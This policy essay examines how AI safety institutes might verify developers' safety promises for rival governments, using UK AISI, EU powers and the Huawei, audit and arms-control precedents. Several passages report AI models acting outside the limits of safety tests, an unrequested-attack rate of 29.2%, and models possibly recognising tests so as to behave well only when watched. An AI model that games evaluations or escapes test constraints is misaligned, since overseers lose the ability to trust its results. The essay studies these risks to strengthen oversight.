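UK AISI already has much of the access that an attestor would need for claims about capabilities and safeguards, but it has no developer commitment to verify. OpenAI had not promised to keep Astra's rate of unrequested attacks below a set figure, so the measured rate of 29.2% broke no commitment. If OpenAI had promised a rate below 10%, the two sides would immediately have argued about whether the promise covered the model with its classifiers on or off, because UK AISI tested it with them off and customers get it with them on.

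Test results may also become weaker evidence of conduct as models improve. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a model could behave perfectly during testing and still break its developer's promise in real use. The likelihood ratio of a clean finding would then move towards 1, however honest the institute was.

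The friendly relationship also makes it easy to miss how much depends on goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic can stop cooperating without giving a reason and lose little, as Anthropic showed in September. A relying party could not treat a missed test as a breach. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reports that when a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

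### Chinese developers and British neutrality

UK AISI's list of its announcements and findings, updated to 26 October 2026, includes no agreement with a Chinese developer. There may be a confidential one, but UK AISI usually announces its partnerships. The Chinese models it has tested were open-weight, so it could download them. It assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so the third-country institute and the rival country's institute worked together on that Chinese developer's model.

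Beijing would find other reasons to doubt British neutrality. Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946. UK AISI reported that its first-year advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but was not among the eleven governments that agreed at the same summit to work with leading companies on safety testing.

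Money and jobs also tie Britain to the American developers. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, as part of a package that also gave UK AISI an extra £120 million of public money. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser until mid-2025, now leads Anthropic's international affairs. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the British strategy as acting as an "honest broker" (the article prints the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds). If Britain accepts help from one side, it will have to explain to the other how it remains neutral, even if none of the credits go to the institute itself.

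On the other hand, Britain wants China's support for an international AI pact. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, hopes to conclude the pact when Britain hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He needs both American and Chinese agreement, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Chinese agreement would be harder to get if a British institute appeared to be working for American intelligence.

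Beijing's doubts would weaken some British findings much more than others. Suppose that a neutral institute clears 95% of developers that kept their commitment and 20% of those that broke it. Suppose also that Beijing is 70% confident that an American developer kept its commitment, and thinks UK AISI is equally likely to be neutral or to behave like the lenient home institute in the earlier example.

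| How Beijing sees UK AISI | Confidence after a clean finding | Confidence after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92% | 13% |
| Equally likely to be neutral or lenient | 83% | 13% |
| Lenient | 77% | 13% |

An adverse finding about an American developer convinces Beijing equally in all three cases, since neither a neutral institute nor a lenient one has much reason to invent it. The reports on cheating and on Astra therefore count for more in Beijing than any British statement of independence. But Beijing would need a clean finding before it held back its own developers, and it would suspect a clean finding of being lenient. If the developer under test were Chinese, Beijing would instead expect a British institute to be biased towards finding fault.

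### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can require developers to give it access, whereas UK AISI has to ask for it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The law covers any provider that puts such a model on the European market, whether it is based in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

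The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if a serious risk needs investigating, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

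Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit would be €900 million. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine, so a refusal would look more suspicious than under a voluntary scheme.

The Commission also comes closer than UK AISI to checking whether developers keep their promises. Developers of the most advanced models that sign the code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to writing a safety framework, following it and reporting to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, though the EU AI Act also binds companies that did not sign.

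It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its new powers against any developer. Europe obtained its access to Mythos through negotiation. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the Commission, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. The Act's duties depend mainly on a model reaching the European market, so a developer can keep its most sensitive model largely out of the Commission's reach by not offering it there. A model that never leaves the developer's own computers is even harder for the Commission to reach.

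Collecting a fine could be difficult too. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and earns almost nothing in Europe has little there for the Commission to seize. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but copies would already be on thousands of European computers.

If the Commission rules against an American developer, a rival would have good reason to take the decision seriously. The Commission has to give reasons, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, so a careless accusation is likely to be publicly discredited. The Commission also risks retaliation when it punishes an American company. Trump threatened trade retaliation in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case. Beijing could therefore believe a decision that an American developer had broken its own safety framework, though an appeal might take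 years.

The Commission gives a rival much less evidence when a developer behaves well. It has no duty to certify that a company kept its word, and it may close an inquiry without publishing what it saw, partly because the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and source code. If no fine follows, observers in Beijing or Washington cannot tell whether the Commission investigated and found nothing, did not investigate, or decided that the case was not worth a trade dispute.

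## Precedents for inspection by an interested government

No government is publicly known to have inspected a rival country's AI developer from the inside, but other fields offer precedents. Britain arranged for cleared evaluators to read Huawei's source code. An American regulator reviews the files of Chinese audit firms. For most of the three decades after 1988, Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. In each case, the inspectors answered to a government with a stake in what they found.

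### Huawei's code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. The government wanted to know whether the equipment Huawei wanted to sell for Britain's telephone networks was safe. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, while British intelligence vetted its staff of about 40, according to Capacity Media.

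In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* reported. The committee wanted GCHQ employees to staff the centre or, failing that, GCHQ to oversee it much more closely. After a review by the National Security Adviser, published as the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the government chose closer oversight and set up an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of GCHQ's cyber security arm (since 2016 the NCSC) chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments and telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in disagreements and led the appointment of the centre's senior staff.

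The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the centre inspected Huawei's products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre decided which products the centre would examine. Huawei's headquarters then had to supply the source code within 30 days and any hardware within 12 weeks. The evaluators needed Developed Vetting security clearance, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. They examined the code in a building that both British security officials and Huawei had approved, and sent their results to the telephone companies that used the equipment. The board reported to the National Security Adviser once a year.

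Security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. In 2020 they found that Huawei had fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late and had let the letter giving the centre's director control over money and staff expire. The board concluded that neither problem had affected the centre's work. The auditors did not assess the evaluators' competence or whether the arrangement made sense.

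In 2018 the centre completed 39 evaluations of Huawei products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the evaluators counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Elsewhere, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code look safer than it was.

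More important for attestation, the evaluators could not show that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. To show this, they had to build the product from source and compare the result with the version Huawei shipped. When they tried this with four products, they found Huawei's build process so disordered that the board could give only "limited assurance". By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that met the requirement.

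Direct access also revealed problems that Huawei's documents did not. When the board met at Huawei's Shanghai site in June 2018, the company presented its process for managing software components. The NCSC then chose a component and had engineers query the live development database, which showed that the process permitted an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known vulnerabilities. The centre had described many of the same weaknesses in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. An evaluator that saw only what Huawei chose to present might never have settled the dispute.

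The reports deserve more trust than those of an ordinary interested inspector, because the board that unanimously approved them included Huawei executives. The 2019 report also contains a finding in Huawei's favour from an intelligence agency that might have preferred the opposite. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

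But Huawei had to accept that GCHQ's people would learn about flaws in its products. The board's confidentiality rule barred members from copying or disclosing what they learned without the owner's written consent, but did not explicitly bar an agency from using it. There is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited a flaw found in Banbury, and any such flaw would have been less useful once the telephone companies and Huawei also knew about it. Huawei still had reason to worry, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the American NSA had broken into the company's servers.

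### Why the findings did not decide Huawei's future

In January 2020 the British government let Huawei stay in the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, with its share capped at 35%. The NCSC's (2020) reasons for treating the company as high risk included its poor engineering, its large market share, China's National Intelligence Law, cyberattacks by the Chinese state, and American sanctions. Even if inspectors had found no flaws in Huawei's code, all of these reasons except the first would have remained.

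American policy then ended even this limited role. In May 2020 the United States restricted the transfer to Huawei of items made with American technology, and the rule appeared to cover transfers within the company. The centre was part of Huawei UK, so the sanctions could have stopped it from receiving the products and designs it was supposed to examine. In a separate analysis, the NCSC concluded that the British scheme was not viable while the sanctions lasted. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around different chips or build its own tools, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the result. In November the centre moved to a new company outside the sanctions, but the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) had already announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year.

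Accounts differ on how much of this was politics. RUSI's *The UK’s New Way on Huawei* argues that the new advice reflected Huawei's ability to function as a supplier, not a revised view of China's intentions. Fortune (2020) puts more weight on pressure from Washington and from Conservative MPs, and Segal (2020) adds the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. These explanations are compatible, because the sanctions gave ministers a technical reason for a ban that many of their own MPs already wanted. The government did not base its official case for the ban on any new finding by the centre in Huawei's code.

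In its last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability reported to it in 2020, but that there had been "no overall improvement" in the quality the NCSC expected. The centre kept operating, but according to Total Telecom, which cites The Telegraph, ministers have not published an annual report since 2021. As with CAISI in 2026, officials kept the inspectors but stopped publishing reports, which were the only part of the arrangement outsiders could use.

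### Chinese audit files in Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron fraud, as a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the files to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. Foreign firms must also submit to inspection, including those in China that audit companies traded in New York.

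China refused for more than a decade to admit inspectors from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It argued that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would infringe its sovereignty. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents in enforcement cases, but did not allow inspections. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York during this time, so Beijing faced almost no consequences for refusing.

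The United States increased the penalty for blocking audit inspections after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It bans trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put more than 150 companies at risk of a trading ban.

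China and the PCAOB signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete, unredacted files, keep the information it needed, and interview the auditors. Chinese regulators would hand over the files and take part in the interviews. Inspectors could read some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not take it away.

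The inspections took place in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent about nine weeks there from September 2022, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access and cancelled its 2021 determination. Its reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked evidence for its opinion, not that the client's accounts were false. The inspectors also chose higher-risk audits, so the rate of seven in eight can't be generalized to all Chinese audits.

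The PCAOB's published reports name the audit firm but disguise its clients. Criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The PCAOB can share what it learns, including details left out of the public report, with the SEC and in some cases with prosecutors. It can also impose its own penalties, and in November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland China and Hong Kong firms $7 million over cheating in internal training tests.

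Some audit files may have been out of reach before the inspectors arrived. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but many observers suspected that Beijing did not want foreigners reading their audit papers. If so, "full access" covered only companies that Beijing was willing to expose. An AI developer could similarly avoid inspection by moving its most sensitive work to an organisation outside the agreement.

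The PCAOB had not reversed its finding on access by the end of 2025. It will not be clear whether the 2026 inspections went as smoothly until the board reports on them, which usually takes many months. China's consent depends on its companies' US listings, and it could lapse if those companies found enough investors in Hong Kong or if Washington delisted them for reasons unrelated to inspections.

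### Missiles at short notice

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. The host learned which site the inspectors wanted to visit only after they had landed, and then had nine hours to take them there. Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout and took photographs for them on request.

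Up to 30 inspectors could also live outside one missile factory on each side. The Soviet team watched a plant in Magna, Utah, and the American team watched one at Votkinsk in the Urals. Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine at the gate, and the two governments agreed how much of the missile it could show, so that inspectors could tell the two types apart without seeing the whole design.

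Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, but the treaty's ban on the missiles continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, based on intelligence that it mostly did not publish. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Continued inspections might not have revealed a secret programme, because they covered only declared sites.

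New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When a team reached such a base, its hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the team picked one missile to check. The hosts opened the missile's nose section with the contents covered, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with an agreed type of neutron detector. Both sides signed a report before the team left, and each kept a copy.

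Counting the warheads on one missile at a time can expose widespread cheating. If Russia had put an undeclared warhead on one missile in ten, a single random check would have had a 10% chance of catching it, and ten checks would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had cheated on only one missile in fifty, ten checks would have had about an 18% chance of catching it, but the extra warheads would have mattered less.

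Washington and Moscow paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that sanctions and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. None of these steps was prompted by an inspector finding a surplus warhead. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty expired in February 2026 and the great powers have little interest in new arms control.

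### Why the inspected side agreed

| | Huawei centre | Audit inspections | Missile inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the inspected side agreed | Sales to British telephone companies | Share listings in New York | The right to inspect the other side |
| What inspectors examined | Source code and hardware | Files on selected audits | Declared missiles, launchers and sites |
| Who saw the raw material | The centre, the NCSC and telephone companies | The PCAOB, the SEC and sometimes prosecutors | The two governments |
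| What outsiders could read | Annual reports until 2021 | Reports with clients' names removed | Mostly totals |
| What disrupted it | American sanctions | No new refusal by the end of 2025 | The pandemic, then the war in Ukraine |

Huawei and the Chinese audit firms gave access because they would otherwise have lost business. Neither arrangement gave China a matching right to inspect, so inspection need not be reciprocal when the inspecting government controls something the other side badly wants. China has used its own market in a similar way. In 2003 Microsoft, which wanted to sell to Chinese government offices, agreed to let a state security-testing centre read the Windows source code.

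That kind of pressure is weak between the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the Republican chairmen of two House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. The American government does control access to advanced chips, which Chinese developers want. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some sweeping export bans with narrower rules. Access to chips would then create the same kind of pressure as the New York listings did, but Beijing has no comparable hold over American developers.

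The missile treaties depended on reciprocity because neither government could threaten the other with losing a market. American inspectors could look under a cover at a Russian base only if Russian inspectors could do the same in North Dakota. This discouraged abuse, but it also meant that anything that kept one side's inspectors at home was a reason to stop the other side's inspections too. The Huawei centre had a different weakness, because a third government could disable it without breaking a promise to either party. The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a similar effect on British testers.

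The audit inspections and warhead counts were easier to tolerate because they were narrow in scope. An auditor's file on a retailer, for example, contains few military secrets. Huawei gave up far more by opening its source code, and in return it needed a building it had approved and a seat on the board. The rules on what raw material inspectors could keep were strictest where the two sides trusted each other least. American and Russian inspectors left with a signed form and a few agreed photographs, whereas the PCAOB can keep copies of audit papers.

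International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work for an international organisation rather than a single government. They check states' declarations of nuclear material by measuring the material and installing seals and cameras, and the agency reports to a board of governments that includes the United States and China. Its independence is limited because a state can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 with several of the most experienced. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, so the agency has little experience of checking anything either country would prefer to hide.

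### From missiles and source code to model weights

Warhead counting works because a missile is large, takes a long time to build and can be in only one place. Model weights have none of these properties. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a network line of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 13 minutes. An inspector who found the declared copy in Hangzhou could not conclude that it was the only one. Deleting it in front of witnesses, as the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, would be weak evidence that no other copies remained.

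Chips are a better match for the missile treaties. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres without waiting for new technology, and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They also describe a limit on connections between chips, which inspectors could check from the wiring. Chips would be in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Like the cover over a warhead, this would let inspectors check one property without reading the developer's code. Inspectors might still have to visit quite small data centres, because a developer could cheat by spreading training over many of them.

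To check whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work, inspectors need something closer to the Huawei centre, because a limit on chips would show neither. As in code review, a model evaluator searches for weaknesses, cannot be sure of finding them all and learns things that would help an attacker. Confirming that the tested weights are the ones in use should be easier than it was with Huawei's software, because a hash can identify the file. But the evaluator would still have to track changes to the safeguards around the model, much as the centre tried to track Huawei's builds.

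Speed would also be a problem. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, which suited equipment that stayed in a network for a decade. DeepSeek released V4 Pro about fifteen months after R1. An institute working at the centre's pace would often report on models their developers had already replaced.

PCAOB audit inspections are the closest precedent for checking claims about records, such as whether a developer reported its incidents. PCAOB staff choose the files themselves, read them in full and question the people who wrote them, and an AI inspector could do the same with incident logs. But the rules require audit firms to keep their papers in a standard form, and a missing page is a deficiency. Unless AI developers had a similar duty to keep records, an inspector who found nothing in the log could not tell whether no incident had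 occurred or one had gone unrecorded.

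## Arranging the institutes so that a rival could rely on them

The institutes could take on attestation in stages, starting with exchanges that don't require access to any developer's files. The table lists five arrangements, from least to most demanding.

| Arrangement | Access it needs | What leaks | What a cheat would try | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | None to any model | What each side can and cannot yet measure | Share old tests and keep the good ones | Meetings continue, but neither side changes a test |
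| Each institute tests its own developers by a common protocol | The home institute's usual access | Scores, and the tasks themselves | Coach the developer, or run the test half-heartedly | A home institute never reports a breach |
| A third-country institute repeats the tests | The unreleased model | The model's answers, perhaps to the institute's allies | Submit a specially prepared model | Access arrives only after launch |
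| A joint team | The model, on computers both sides trust | Answers and testing tricks, to both governments | Dispute every result until it is out of date | Members issue separate statements |
| Each institute inspects the other's developers | Premises, logs and staff | Security layout and training methods | Move the work to a site nobody declared | Refused visas and postponed visits |

### Exchanging test methods

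Washington and Beijing are closest to the first of these, since Bessent said in November that they would share testing methods in their dialogue. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had already suggested a similarly modest start at a Brookings discussion in October, China Daily reports. He proposed exchanges on loss of control, on models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and on sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain a model during testing. Both countries need better sandboxes. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside American models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests this year.

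Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" at the same event, starting with incidents that are already public. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that an incident channel would require only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He wants named contacts and an agreed classification of incidents. The classification would also help an attestor, who can check a promise to report "serious" incidents only if both sides define "serious" the same way. Chinese leaders speak about the risks in more general terms. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research group that worries about losing control of AI, quotes a statement about making sure people can "press the stop button at critical moments". Such statements make the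 subject safe for Chinese officials to discuss, but don't commit any agency to anything.

The US and China may be diverging on what counts as a failed test. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) see a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. With different benchmarks, each government could honestly pass its own developers and fail the other's.

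Rival countries could work on a common test through standards bodies. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and attacking it to find weaknesses. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and China all attended the April meeting that considered the proposal. Such standards usually take years to develop. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control requires.

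### A common protocol and the international network

If institutes all used the same tasks and scoring to test their own countries' developers, they would have less room to go easy on them. The best evidence on whether institutes can get the same results comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China was left out when the network began in November 2024, as DigiChina noted, and is still not a member.

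The group, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Two months later, NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That statement would not encourage Beijing to treat the network's protocols as neutral. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests an observer tier whose members could join individual projects. A Chinese institute could then take part in a test without getting a vote on how the network is run.

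The network's first exercise showed how much friendly institutes' results can differ. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results.

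| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes' software read the answers differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. The institutes found this only by sharing their code and logs. The reading scores differed because each institute had chosen its own prompts. If a developer had promised that its model would score below 80 on SQuAD2.0, the British and Singaporean results would have shown the promise kept, but the American result would have shown it broken. The three institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests, so that disputes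 over method would at least take place before anyone knew whom they would favour.

In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the AI grader and the native speakers disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the warning. Local law also affected the tests. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where the poem had been out of copyright since 2016. The United States and China would disagree about far more than copyright, so it makes sense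 to begin with hacking tasks, where a computer can check whether the attack worked.

The third exercise did include hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on baseline settings for testing two open-weight models on two public sets of tasks, then varied the settings one at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most variations made little difference to the success rate, but that faults in the test environment may have lowered it. On one task set, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of such a fault. The instructions for one task named the file to read as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. More capable models might have found a way round these faults. Such faults are still the worse kind of error for an attestor, because they make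 a dangerous model look safe.

Neither of the later reports lists the United States as a participant, so the network's exercises give little evidence of how the present American centre would work under a shared protocol. The network has since written down some common rules. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) says that evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, record each change they make to a prompt, and check AI graders against human judgement. It does not cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. Checking a promise about hacking would involve all three. UK AISI says the members will work on agents next.

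### Repeating the tests in a third country

A third-country institute that repeated the tests could catch a home institute that misreported its scores, but not a fault that both institutes shared. For example, if it ran the same software as the home institute, the model it tested would also look for "encrypt.txt". A common protocol makes results comparable but also spreads any mistake in it, so the second institute should keep the agreed scoring and write some of its own tasks.

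An institute also has to run the model itself. If it only writes the test questions, it can vouch for them but not for the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes leading each of the network's three exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though the records may be incomplete and either may have preferred other work. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and the right to publish separately. China would probably insist on both before joining a test led by anyone else.

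Singapore might suit Beijing better than Britain would. Its institute has worked with both BAAI and Google and led much of the network's testing. But Singapore also lets American warships use its naval base, which a Chinese official could easily cite as a reason to reject the institute's findings.

### A joint team and its deadlocks

American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. According to NIST, they ran separate but complementary tests and showed OpenAI the findings before launch. A team of Americans and Chinese would need tighter arrangements, because each side would suspect the other of copying the model. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. The developer could load its model there, and neither side could leave with a copy.

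The team would still have to agree on a finding. Suppose one half behaves like the lenient home institute in the earlier example and the other like the hostile rival. If the two err independently, the relying party can multiply their likelihood ratios, so two clean findings give a combined ratio of 1.4 × 8 = 11.2.

| Home finding | Rival finding | Cases where the developer kept its word | Cases where it broke it | Confidence afterwards |
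|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 700 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 274.4 | 300 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 10.5 | 96% |
| Clean | Adverse | 700 × 0.98 × 0.60 = 411.6 | 300 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 199.5 | 67% |
| Adverse | Clean | 700 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 5.6 | 300 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 55% |
| Adverse | Adverse | 700 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 8.4 | 300 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 85.5 | 9% |

If the home institute and the rival both report clean findings, the relying party's confidence rises from 70% to 96%. The rival's clean finding alone would have raised it to 95%, so the home institute's signature adds only one percentage point. In the most common outcome, 611 of the 1,000 cases, the home institute says the developer kept its word and the rival says it did not. Confidence then falls only from 70% to 67%, so the relying party learns almost nothing after waiting weeks.

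A chair from a third country could break the tie. Suppose the majority decides and the chair, like the neutral institute in the earlier British example, clears 95% of developers that kept their commitment and 20% of those that broke it. The team would then reach a clean finding in 722 cases, giving 93% confidence that the developer had kept its commitment. It would reach an adverse finding in the rest, lowering that confidence to about 10%. A clean finding from the chair alone would give 92% confidence. In practice the two governments would be relying on the chair's judgment, though they might accept it more readily if their own people had taken part.

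### Inspecting each other's developers

Mutual inspection could cover all five claims, including weight security and limits on training. As with the missile treaties, each side would have a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation.

Reciprocity also lets the two governments trade clearances. Washington could clear a Chinese developer if Beijing cleared an American one, and each would tell its own institute to issue a clean finding. The findings would then agree because of the bargain, and the multiplication above would no longer be valid. If there is one chance in five of such a bargain, the probability of two clean findings is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.51 when the developer kept its commitment, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.23 when it did not. The combined likelihood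 ratio falls from 11.2 to about 2.3, and confidence reaches only 84%, compared with 83% for the rival's signature alone with the same chance of a political order.

Honest institutes can also miss the same breach. If half of all breaches involved a model hidden from both institutes, neither could tell those cases from innocent ones, and two clean findings would leave the relying party 81% confident that there was no breach. Adding a third institute would not help much if it were shown the same declared model, so the intelligence services would still have to search for hidden models.

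A relying party can watch for governments trading findings by checking whether the findings are issued in pairs or just before summits. It can also ask for the evidence, because two governments could change their signed findings more easily than several hundred logged test runs of which a third country holds a copy.

### A cyber promise from draft to withdrawal

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese developer each agree not to release a model with dangerous hacking ability unless it has adequate safeguards. The companies have to sign the agreement along with the governments, because the companies hold the models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the planned alert system. The figures below are illustrative.

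The promise might read, "Until 31 December 2027, the company will not publish, sell or lend a model that solves more than 40% of the agreed hacking tasks with its safeguards off, unless users can reach the model only through safeguards that have passed the agreed test." "Lend" covers previews for favoured partners. The promise does not cover use inside the company, because neither developer would agree to stop its own research. The two governments would probably also exempt their own military and intelligence agencies, and the finding should record any such exemption.

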